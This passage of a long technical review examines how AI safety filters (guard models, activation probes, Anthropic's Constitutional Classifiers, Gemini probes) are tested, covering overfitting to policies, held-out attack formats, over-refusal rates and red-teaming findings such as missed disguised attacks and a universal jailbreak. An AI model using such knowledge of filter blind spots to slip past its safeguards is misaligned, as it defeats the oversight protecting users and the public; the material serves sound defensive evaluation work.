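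The two sides can also disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose a bank's policy covers only financial misconduct and a customer asks how to build a bomb. A filter that follows the policy strictly would let the request through, though the bank would probably want to know about it. The developer has to decide such cases before testing, because letting the request through is correct only if the policy is read strictly. The tests below mostly treat the written policy as complete.

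### Comparing guard models with general models

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether guard models carry over to a new policy. Their familiar policy is a list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons that many guard models follow. Two of their test sets, Aegis 2.0 and AILuminate, use versions of this list. Aegis 2.0 contains both harmful and harmless prompts, while AILuminate contains only harmful ones. A third set, Do-Not-Answer, also contains only harmful prompts and mixes familiar categories with new ones, such as treating a chatbot as a human.

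The unfamiliar policy covers financial services and has eight categories, including confidential disclosure, financial misconduct and financial impartiality. The test set has 2,333 prompts. Some of the categories, such as defamation and personal data, closely resemble ones in the MLCommons list, so the policy is only partly new.

To check whether the financial prompts are simply harder, Liu and colleagues paired each guard model with the general-purpose model behind it and gave both the policy for each test. These are the F1 scores:

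| Guard model | Guard, Aegis to finance | General model, Aegis to finance | Extra loss of the guard, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.73 to 0.58 | 0.72 to 0.54 | −3 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.77 to 0.65 | 0.83 to 0.81 | 10 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 to 0.65 | 0.82 to 0.81 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 to 0.70 | 0.84 to 0.80 | 10 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.85 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 | 5 |

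Llama-Guard-3-8B lost 12 points and its general counterpart lost 2. If those 2 points reflect how much harder the financial prompts are, overfitting to the training policy is the obvious candidate to explain the other 10. IBM's Granite Guardian also lost only 2 points, so a specialised model doesn't have to do much worse on a new policy. One possible reason is that IBM trained it on an unusually wide range of risks. Its practice of judging one category at a time is a less likely reason, because ShieldGemma does the same and lost far more.

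The smallest pair is an exception because Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct flagged nearly every financial prompt. It caught 98% of the harmful ones, but its precision was only 38%. Flagging every prompt would have given about the same F1, so this model is not useful as a control.

F1 also doesn't show where the 10 points come from. Llama-Guard-3-8B's recall fell from 66% to 55% and the general model's fell from 90% to 83%, so the guard lost only 4 points more recall. The rest of the gap comes from false positives. If about 55% of the Aegis prompts and 37% of the financial prompts are harmful, which fits the other results, the general model's false-positive rate fell from roughly 33% to 13%, while the guard's rose from about 6% to 8%. The general model apparently found the harmless financial prompts much easier than the harmless Aegis prompts, which kept its F1 higher.

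The two sets with only harmful prompts avoid this complication, because recall is the only score. From AILuminate to Do-Not-Answer, Llama-Guard-3-8B's recall fell from 64% to 43%, while its counterpart's fell from 83% to 80%. In all five pairs, the guard's change in recall was 10 to 23 points worse than the general model's. Granite Guardian's recall fell 12 points, while its counterpart's rose 10. So the evidence for overfitting doesn't come only from the financial prompts, and Granite Guardian's good result on those prompts may not hold for other policies.

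The misses are concentrated where the policy least resembles what the filter was trained on. On Do-Not-Answer, Llama-Guard-3-8B missed 8% of the prompts about illegal activity and 92% of those about misleading information. On the financial prompts, it missed 63% of the impartiality cases, but these were also hard for the general 8B model, which missed 39%.

Some results in the paper's text don't match its tables. Llama-Guard-3-8B falls from 0.76 to 0.62 in the text, but from 0.77 to 0.65 in the table. On the harder task of naming which category a harmful prompt violates, its score falls from 0.47 to 0.38 in the text but rises slightly in the table, from 0.51 to 0.53. The tables are probably right, because their F1 scores agree with the precision and recall beside them.

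The second discrepancy matters more, because Liu and colleagues conclude that general models consistently beat guards on unseen policies. But the guard did better at naming the financial category in four of the five pairs. The general models' clear advantage is in deciding whether a financial prompt is harmful.

### Training on altered policies

If a guard model sees the same policy with every training example, it can learn to label the examples without using the policy. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues propose Augmented Policy Training, which adds a second copy of each example with an altered policy. This doubled the Aegis 2.0 training set from 24,096 prompts to 48,192. They altered the policies in two ways.

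Category deletion removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. It always keeps at least one category that a harmful prompt violates, so the prompt remains harmful, but the number of the correct category may change. Liu and colleagues applied this to 16,344 prompts.

In guideline editing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, rewrote the policy so that a harmless prompt violated it. For example, a request for a list of perverse words to call someone is harmless under the original policy but becomes harmful once the definition of harassment forbids lists of insults. The method produced 7,752 examples, 4,788 of which involve a new category, such as manipulation or animal welfare. The same prompt appears with two policies and two labels, so the filter has to use the policy to get both right.

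To find out what the altered policies contribute, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same two small models in the ordinary way, on the original Aegis examples alone:

| Model and training | F1, Aegis | F1, finance | Recall, Do-Not-Answer | F1 for naming the financial category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, no extra training | 0.72 | 0.54 | 95% | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.71 | 62% | 0.02 |
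| Llama-3.2-1B, altered policies | 0.87 | 0.83 | 78% | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no extra training | 0.82 | 0.81 | 74% | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.75 | 64% | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B, altered policies | 0.87 | 0.80 | 57% | 0.34 |

The last column shows overfitting to the policy most clearly. After ordinary fine-tuning, both models identified the category with an F1 of 0.80 on Aegis but close to zero on finance. They had probably learned what each category number means in the Aegis policy and kept using those meanings when the numbers stood for something else. Memorizing those meanings doesn't help if the categories are renumbered during training.

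For Llama, the altered policies also raised F1 for detecting harm by 12 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The result matches Granite Guardian's 0.83 and beats Llama-Guard-3-8B, though both are about eight times as large. Gemma benefited much less. On finance, it scored 0.81 before any training, 0.75 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.80 with the altered policies, so the method recovered most of what ordinary fine-tuning had lost. On Do-Not-Answer, the version trained with altered policies had the lowest recall of the three.

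Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on Llama. Duplicating the original examples lowered F1 on finance from 0.71 to 0.67, so the gain doesn't come from more data. Category deletion alone gave 0.77 and guideline editing alone gave 0.67. With editing alone, the model caught every harmful prompt at a precision of 50%. At most 39% of the prompts are harmful, so flagging all of them would give a precision of at most 39%, and Liu and colleagues' description of the model as flagging everything can't be quite right. Combining deletion and editing gave an F1 of 0.83. Shuffling the category order as well added nothing.

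Liu and colleagues did not train on the financial policy, but they set aside 800 financial prompts and used them for validation, alongside prompts from Aegis. Any choice they made using the financial prompts could have improved their filter's results on the financial test, and the developers of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma did not have those prompts. The medical and legal policies are a cleaner test, but their test sets contain only harmful prompts, so the results can't show which filter is best. On the medical set, the retrained Llama caught 99%, compared with 68% for Llama-Guard-3-8B and 95% for the untrained Llama, which flags nearly everything. On the legal and regulatory set, the retrained model caught 77%, compared with 60% after ordinary fine-tuning and 90% for the untrained model.

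*UniGuard* reports a narrower benefit from putting policies into the training data. Adding examples from the training half of the PolicyGuardBench benchmark raised the model's score on the test half from 64.8 to 70.3, but the gains on two other benchmarks were much smaller. Both halves cover the same safety domain, so the larger gain was on policies of a kind the model had trained on.

### Does the filter apply the rules it receives?

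Most policies forbid many of the same things, so a filter will often score well under a new policy even if it ignores the policy's text and relies on its training. A sharper test of whether the filter uses the policy keeps the content fixed and changes only the rules.

Developers of image filters have started to test them under more than one policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) criticises earlier work for training and testing each filter under a single policy, even when the developers advertised it as configurable. It uses five policies, so that a filter can be trained on one and tested on the others. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes a measure that tests a filter on the same image under two policies that should lead to opposite verdicts. The filter gets credit only if both verdicts are right, so a filter that ignores the policy scores zero.

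The benchmark also has separate test sets for the policy families used in training and for held-out definitions. A filter called SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B scored 62.5 on the first set and 39.5 on the second. But "training" here appears to mean the training of the benchmark's own model, so an outside filter may score lower on the second set only because that set is harder.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) ran a similar test on text. For each unsafe sample, it deleted only the rules the sample violated, which changed the correct verdict to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to follow custom policies, did so in only 36% and otherwise kept flagging content that no remaining rule forbade.

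DynaGuard's accuracy also depended on the order of the rules, which shouldn't matter. When Li and colleagues rearranged them, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while that of the reasoning version of Qwen barely changed. Both results suggest that DynaGuard relies partly on what it learned in training about content and about the position of rules.

The models in these comparisons differ in size, so they aren't matched pairs like those of Liu and colleagues. Li and colleagues also propose a competing filter, so they have an interest in showing that existing ones fall short. Qwen3-4B's 64% looks better than it is, because its F1 with the full policy was only 0.27, compared with 0.57 for DynaGuard. A filter's reaction to a deleted rule isn't very informative if the filter doesn't flag violations well when the rule is present.

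Augmented Policy Training might not fix this weakness. Category deletion always leaves a harmful prompt with at least one violated category, and guideline editing only turns harmless prompts into harmful ones. As a result, no training example becomes acceptable because a rule was removed. Liu and colleagues chose this design because a harmful prompt often violates several rules, and it is difficult to rewrite all of them reliably. But an operator like the bank in the earlier test plan, which allows phishing drills for staff, needs a filter that can recognize when a policy permits something.

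### How far can a filter follow a complicated policy?

In contrast to the Llama Guard results, OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-safeguard show that specialising a model made it better at applying written policies. OpenAI's internal test gives the model several policies at once and requires it to label each text correctly under all of them. The 120b model did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was trained from. The smaller version improved from 32.1% to 43.6%. This may be because OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to reason from whatever policy it receives instead of learning one list of harms.

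OpenAI doesn't report whether the policies in this test were also used in training, so the result may reflect policies the model had already seen. The gains were smaller on two public datasets. F1 rose from 80.4% to 82.9% on one that OpenAI published in 2022, and from 76.7% to 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries. OpenAI's larger internal model scored 52.2% on the multi-policy test, so even its best filter made at least one mistake on nearly half of the texts.

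*SafePyramid*, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, is a later outside test with deliberately difficult policies. It contains 1,000 conversations, each with three policies, and the filter must list every rule that the conversation violates. At the first level, each rule can be applied on its own. At the second, some rules have exceptions or apply only under certain conditions. At the third, the policy has a similar structure but uses invented concepts that it defines, so the filter can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

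Zhang and colleagues tested filters in two ways, with the whole policy at once and with one rule at a time. The figures are the share of conversations for which the list was exactly right:

| Level | Average number of rules | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 47.8% |
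| Exceptions and conditions | 29 | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| Invented concepts | 33 | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 12.1% |

These scores understate how accurately the filter judges individual rules, because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. If a filter judges each of 16 rules correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get the full list right only 44% of the time. With 33 rules, that falls to 18%. By the same reasoning, the 38.6% at the first level corresponds to about 94% accuracy on each rule, and the 2.0% at the second level corresponds to about 87%. The 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that marked every rule as not violated would be right about 78% of them.

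The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard and GPT-5.5, a much more capable general model, differ most at the second level. Given the whole policy, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never produced the right list. When it judged one rule at a time, with any relevant exceptions already grouped with that rule, its score rose to 42.3%. So it could apply most of the rules but couldn't work out by itself how they fit together. An operator could do that grouping in advance and run the filter once per rule, but this would take much more compute.

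Length explains only part of the weakness. Even at the first level, a common mistake was to match words in the conversation to words in a rule without checking who said them or whether the speaker endorsed them. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had quoted or rejected as the chatbot's own. Earlier sections described the same reliance on surface wording in probes, which are far smaller than GPT-5.5.

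The benchmark is a limited guide to real filters. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote among models decided the labels. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they sampled, but with 33 rules per policy, even a 1% error rate would cause a fully correct list of violations to be scored as wrong for more than a quarter of conversations. The average conversation violates between five and seven rules, so a filter can miss several and still block the conversation, which may be all the operator needs. The invented concepts isolate one skill, but few companies would write a policy like that.

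### What does training on the new domain add?

Developers can also train a filter on a specific domain instead of building one that takes any policy as input. ExpGuard, for example, is a guard model for finance, medicine and law. Choi and colleagues built its training data by collecting 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and having GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Three other language models labeled each prompt as harmless or as one of 13 harm categories, and the team kept only the prompts that got the same label from at least two models.

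| Filter | F1, finance, medicine and law | Average F1, six public sets of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.173 | 0.684 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.711 | 0.789 |
| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 0.829 | 0.755 |
| WildGuard | 0.844 | 0.842 |
| ExpGuard | 0.933 | 0.857 |

Some general guard models do no worse in a new professional domain. WildGuard did as well on these prompts as on the public sets, and Aegis-Guard did better. ShieldGemma's low score may reflect its instructions more than its abilities. Its F1 on the finance prompts was 0.024, but Liu and colleagues measured 0.70 on their own prompts when they gave it a written financial policy. The two tests used different prompts, so this only suggests that providing the policy makes a large difference.

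Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without the domain data to measure how much that data contributed. F1 on the professional prompts fell from 0.933 to 0.853, and the average on the public sets hardly changed. The domain data therefore improved the filter on professional prompts without making it worse elsewhere, which supports the case for retraining. But even without that data, the filter scored slightly higher than WildGuard.

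The domain data made almost no difference when judging a model's answers instead of users' prompts. ExpGuard scored 0.927 with the data and 0.920 without it, while WildGuard scored 0.774. Most of ExpGuard's advantage on answers must come from something else, such as having more general training data or a closer match between how its training and test sets were labelled.

The 8-point gain is also hard to interpret because the test prompts come from the same process as the training prompts. It includes anything that ExpGuard learned about GPT-4o's style or patterns in the labelling models' decisions. Experts checked only the financial labels, and those experts were co-authors with banking experience. Some labels are also debatable. One prompt asks how to make a risk-free profit by betting with several bookmakers. It was labelled harmful partly because many bookmakers forbid the practice. A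 filter that allows this prompt may be following a different policy rather than making a mistake.

*Poly-Guard* draws on more than 150 real policies in eight domains, such as social media, law and education, and pairs its unsafe examples with safe versions on the same topic. On prompts based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 of 19 guard models was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Hate speech is a standard category in public safety datasets, so the gap probably reflects the models' training data.

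Across four versions of Llama Guard, coverage improved in some areas and worsened in others. Average F1 across 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69. For hate speech, the fourth version did slightly worse than the third. F1 fell much further on examples based on the EU's data protection law, from 0.64 in the second version to 0.06 in the fourth. An operator who relies on a filter to cover something outside its official list should therefore retest that coverage after every update.

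*Poly-Guard* also concludes that larger filters aren't always better, partly because the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8B version. But the 1B model's recall and F1 were both close to 50% in all eight domains, and random guessing would score about the same because the test has equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. The 8B model scored lower than that in some domains because it flagged very little. We can't learn much from either result about how size affects carry-over.

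Operators can combine the two kinds of filter. OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to select the content that its slower policy-reading model examines. This keeps costs down, but a harm that the classifiers miss may never reach the model that has the new policy. A test on a new category therefore has to cover the whole system, because testing the policy-reading model alone would not reveal those misses.

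## How do AI developers test the filters they deploy?

A company that runs an AI model can test its filters in ways that outsiders can't, such as running them on real traffic and paying people to attack them before release. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published detailed accounts of such tests. Google DeepMind's main study covers only cyberattacks, and Anthropic's two studies cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These studies contain good evidence on how filters perform on new formats, authors and disguises, but almost none on new categories of harm.

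### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 conversations that gradually become malicious. The training, validation and test sets share no prompts. The ordinary traffic for training came from one Google service, and the ordinary traffic for validation and testing came from another. The ordinary test traffic consists entirely of coding prompts, which are absent from the validation traffic. The team chose each probe's threshold on the validation data, so it couldn't fit the threshold to the kind of traffic used in the test.

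The test also included very long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks disguised by another language model, none of which were in the training data. The test therefore held out formats and styles of attack, but every attack was still a request for help with cyber misuse.

The team made long attacks by surrounding short harmful requests with large amounts of code. A search for copies proved essential, because 1,711 of the 2,147 resulting attacks contained a request that was also in the training data. Removing them left 436. One appendix still lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, but nearly all the published miss rates equal a whole number of misses divided by 231.

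The table compares two filters, the probe that the team selected for further study and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a filter. The 95% intervals use Wilson's method. The prompt counts used to calculate them come from the paper for ordinary short prompts and known jailbreaks, and are inferred from the published percentages for the other categories.

| Test set | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
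|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% (6.9–10.6) | 8.6% (6.9–10.6) |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% (21.3–31.9) | 13.5% (9.9–18.2) |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% (1.5–6.1) | 6.1% (3.6–9.9) |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% (2.2–2.6) | 8.7% (8.3–9.2) |
| Automatically disguised attacks missed | 42.5% (37.9–47.2) | 20.7% (17.1–24.7) |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% (0.6–0.8) | 0.3% (0.2–0.3) |
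| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 1.2% (0.7–2.3) | 0.7% (0.3–1.6) |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% (3.7–11.9) | 14.1% (9.4–20.6) |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% (5.7–21.8) | 19.7% (11.6–31.3) |

The intervals for known jailbreaks are too narrow because the prompts are far from independent. The team made about 17,000 prompts by applying a list of known jailbreaks to fewer than a thousand harmful requests.

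Neither filter is better overall. The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, but it missed over 40% of the automatically disguised attacks, twice as many as Flash. A new style of attack can be easy or very hard for the same filter to catch, and a test of only known jailbreaks would have made the probe look excellent.

### How the comparison depends on the weights

Kramár and colleagues combine these results into a single weighted error, which was 2.64% for the selected probe, 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They write that another of their probes outperforms all the language models, but their results table lists its error as 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and Pro.

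The selected probe's rank against the two language models, Pro and Flash, changes between two reasonable ways of weighting false alarms. The team first counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as fifty times as bad as a missed attack, then lowered this to ten because the probes were missing too many attacks. With the weight of fifty, the probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. With the weight of ten, the probe had a higher error than both models.

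A weighted average can also hide a serious failure. Under the earlier formula, a standard attention probe (which learns how much weight to give each part of a prompt) scored 0.94%, the same as Pro, although it missed 92% of the attacks in very long prompts. Another design caught all of those attacks but flagged 82% of the ordinary very long prompts. Its false-positive rate on short prompts was only 1.1%, so its developers could not have predicted the problem from short texts.

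The paper's charts include 95% error bars for the weighted error, but the paper doesn't give the numbers. A probe's bar shows how much the result might change if the team trained another hundred versions and picked the best, while a prompted model's bar shows the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts. More test prompts would shrink the prompted model's bar but not the probe's, so comparing the two bars is not a proper test of which filter is better.

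Kramár and colleagues report that using the probe first and sending only the uncertain cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash, although an appendix gives the share as 3%. They show the combined error only in charts and warn that most of the intervals overlap. They also chose the best operating point using the test results. This probably matters little, because they varied only the share of prompts sent to Flash, but the combined filter's advantage in accuracy is less certain than its saving in cost.

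### Could the choice of seed or design have overfitted?

Training a probe starts from random numbers, so training again with a different seed produces a slightly different probe. For each design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This selection makes that version's validation score too optimistic, but it doesn't inflate the test score, which comes from different data.

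Picking the best seed on validation data helped a little, reducing the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median seed. Two unstable designs account for most of that, and the median improvement was 0.3 points. In one of the ten designs, the chosen seed did slightly worse on the test than the median seed. Changing the design mattered much more, as the simplest probe and the best differed by 3.9 points.

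Validation data were also a poor guide to the best seed. For one design, the test error was 7.6% with the median seed, 4.5% with the seed chosen using validation data and 2.2% with the best seed, which nobody could have picked without looking at the test results. The team suggests that a better mix of validation data might have helped.

The automated search for new designs raises a more serious concern. Its gains on validation data only partly carried over to the test. Its feedback also included some very long prompts, a format reserved for testing in the main study, so the search could favour designs that handle long prompts well even though no probe trained on them. Kramár and colleagues retrained the designs on the final training data and doubt that the contamination was significant, partly because the designs also did well on other tasks.

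Appendix A tests the designs from the search on Gemma-2 9B, an open model, using public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news topics. The designs had a median AUC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression. The standard attention probe did equally well on these tasks, despite its failures on very long prompts. These results are evidence that the designs are useful outside cybersecurity. But none of the tasks concerns harmful requests, and the test data for each task come from the same distribution as its training data, so the results don't show whether a filter trained on one harm can detect another.

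The designs that people invented have a milder version of the same problem. The team developed some of them because attention probes performed badly on very long prompts. It also chose its "selected probe" after comparing test results, rejecting a probe with a lower error because that probe's results varied more. Although the probes weren't trained on very long prompts, the people designing them already had such prompts in mind. To check whether a design overfits, the team would need to test it on a format that nobody had considered before the design was final.

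The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but the paper gives no error rates for the deployed version.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first study, *Constitutional Classifiers* from early 2025, describes two systems. The first was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much for normal use. The second had a policy covering chemical weapons and was practical enough to deploy. It used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

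A language model without the usual safety training generated most of the data. It wrote requests for each permitted and restricted topic in the policy, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The team added translations, paraphrases, disguised versions and automatically generated attacks, as well as harmless texts from contractors.

The test used ten questions about chemical weapons, each disguised in many ways. The held-out part contained 5,681 attempts whose disguises had not been used to augment the training data. These attempts were new ways of asking the same ten questions, in a category the filter was trained on. Ten questions are also a small sample. When outsiders tried to get the prototype to answer a separate set of ten questions, four reports contained a substantial answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

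Claude guarded by classifiers blocked 95% of the held-out attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. The 95% includes attempts that Claude itself refused, so it isn't the classifiers' recall. If Claude refused 14 of every 100 attempts and 5 still succeeded, the classifiers stopped the other 81, or about 94% of the 86 that Claude didn't refuse.

The downside was that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, or about 19 conversations. With so few, the true rise could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. According to the study, the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions, which are much closer to the restricted topics than ordinary traffic.

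The developers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false alarms in separate harmless data. The main text doesn't make clear whether they excluded the held-out attempts from this step. Choosing two thresholds on thousands of examples should cause little bias by itself. However, the study also recommends updating the policy when an evaluation reveals a weakness, and building evaluation sets that are reliable for "hill climbing", which means repeatedly changing a system to raise its score. A test set used in these ways gradually becomes development data.

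The held-out set was also easier than the ordinary one for the output classifier, which reads only Claude's answers. The study offers two explanations. The new disguises changed the requests, so the answers were not necessarily new to the output classifier. These disguises were also more likely to make Claude's answers worse, and poor answers may have looked more suspicious. A developer with several filters therefore has to check that the test is new for each one.

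Testing this system on other kinds of harm would make little sense, because its list of content to let through includes harmful requests outside chemistry, such as help with phishing or fake identity documents. The developers included these requests to keep the classifiers focused on chemical weapons, so other safeguards have to deal with them.

### The 2026 version

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), changes both the filter and the test. A single classifier reads the question and answer together, because some harmful answers look harmless without the question. In the final system, a probe on Claude's activations checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines both scores. The training data are again synthetic.

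The stored test set contains about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, and the team included only people whose exchanges had never been used for training. This holds data out better than the 2025 test did, because the same attacker's habits can't appear in both the training and test sets. But the topic stayed the same, and every exchange concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

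About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe used alone, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The probe's recall can't be calculated from that rate alone, because an attack also counts as a failure if Claude's answer contained too little harmful detail, and the paper doesn't give the share of attacks that would have succeeded without a filter. In a sample from the 2025 programme, only about 16% succeeded even against a model without safety training. If the share was similar here, the probe let through about one in eleven of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

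Combining the probe with a classifier did better than either alone, and better than combining two classifiers. The probe's and classifier's mistakes overlapped less than two classifiers' mistakes did. The team chose the weights for each combination on the test set, which favours the combinations slightly. But equal weights were close to the best for the probe and classifier, so this choice can't explain much of the improvement.

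The final system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been harmful, so at most 0.05% of queries were false alarms. The test can't measure recall without a search of the other 99.95% for harmful queries.

The paper compares this 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 study, which suggests a large improvement. But the 0.38% was for a different policy and different traffic. When Anthropic rebuilt the 2025 design for a direct comparison, it refused 0.073%. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one:

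| System | Attempts to break it | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

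The final design's main advantage is cost. It adds about 3.5% as much computation as the rebuilt 2025 design.

### What the attacks on these systems found

The attempts in the table come from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system. A stored test is fixed, but red-teamers can adapt their attacks to the filter. In the 2025 programme, an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the target questions.

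Anthropic also replayed a sample of those attempts against its improved classifiers, and fewer succeeded than against the prototype. According to the study, this result may not be representative, since the attackers had designed their attempts to defeat the prototype. Any stored collection of attacks has the same limitation, because once the filter changes, the collection only tests how the new filter handles attacks designed for the old one.

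For the 2026 systems, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one. That is the lowest rate in the table, but it is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system were as weak as the rebuilt 2025 design, testers would find an average of about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts and would have a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, although one person may submit thousands of similar ones.

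Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the rebuilt design. This is stronger evidence of progress. But between rounds Anthropic also changed the rewards, the Claude model behind the filters and some of the questions, so the filters may not explain all of the improvement.

A universal jailbreak may exist even if testers don't find one. No participant in the paid programme found one for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Attackers may also find faults unrelated to the classifier's judgement. In 2025, a programming error let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have counted those answers as blocked.

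*Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting on a limited set of cases, and it recommends regular red-teaming as well. Red-teaming can't replace a held-out set, because it doesn't measure how many ordinary harmful requests the filter catches. It counts successful attacks, and that count depends on the attackers' skill and effort.

### Filters that change after deployment

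A developer who regularly retrains a filter has to repeat the test each time. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guardrail that goes through rounds of retraining, each with a new scenario. Before deploying an update, the developers check its F1 on the new scenario and the largest drop in F1 on held-out data from any earlier scenario.

This check can mainly reveal whether learning about a new threat has damaged the filter's performance on old ones. It can't predict how the filter will handle the next scenario before training on it. The developers could measure that by scoring the current filter on each new scenario before retraining. This would take little extra work, and the new examples would be a fresh sample for the filter already in use.

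*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production filter for AI agents. It divides its benchmark into separate held-out parts to test successive refinements of the filter's allowlist, a list of what the filter should permit. If the developers use each part only once, the parts work like the batches described earlier, though they all share the patterns of one benchmark. The developers are releasing the benchmark but, for security reasons, not the exact instruction their filter uses. Outsiders can build and test a similar filter, but they can't check the deployed one directly.

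### Official guidance

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published guidance for developers. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan of five principles. The document argues that clear problem statements and evaluations have driven progress elsewhere in machine learning and could do the same for safeguards. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough.

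A safety case has to connect test results to real-world risk, which is harder than measuring recall. The 2025 *Constitutional Classifiers* study makes a rough attempt, using a hypothetical dangerous project with 50 steps that all have to succeed. With full help from an unguarded model, the chance of completing each step is 95%. With the guarded model, the attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise. The chance of completing a step is 95% with a detailed answer and 50% with a partial one, so the average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%.

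Over 50 steps, that modest difference makes success tens of thousands of times less likely. But the result depends heavily on assuming that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try at each. According to the study, real attackers could recover from some mistakes by asking again, and the model is meant as an illustration, not an estimate of risk.

Even with the guidance, better data on the filters is still needed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, as quoted in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describes a fast first classifier that decides whether content is related to biology. A reader would also need to know how often harmful content gets past this classifier.

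### What the developers disclosed

None of the Google DeepMind and Anthropic studies described here reports recall on a labelled sample of harmful requests collected after the filter was frozen. Anthropic's live-traffic tests and red-teaming come closest, because both used systems that were already built. The table lists these two separately from the stored tests.

| Developer and test | What was held out | Sample drawn after the freeze? | Who labelled it | What was published |
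|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini probes | Very long prompts, known jailbreaks, automatically disguised attacks | Not disclosed | Security experts for short attacks and harmless security questions; a language model checked the disguised attacks | Error rates on nine test sets; none for the deployed probe |
| Anthropic, 2025 stored attacks | New disguises for the same ten questions | Not stated in the main text | Language models, using scoring guides also written by a model | Share blocked by the whole system |
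| Anthropic, 2026 stored attacks | People whose attacks were never used in training | Not disclosed | Language models, using scoring guides | Attack success rates, mostly in charts |
| Anthropic, 2026 live traffic | A month of real queries | Yes, but whether the system changed during the month is not disclosed | No labels reported | Share of traffic flagged, no recall |
| Anthropic, 2026 red-teaming | New attacks on the finished system | Yes, but whether the system changed during testing is not disclosed | Language models, using scoring guides | Number of serious vulnerabilities, no recall |

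## When is a fall in the score not overfitting?

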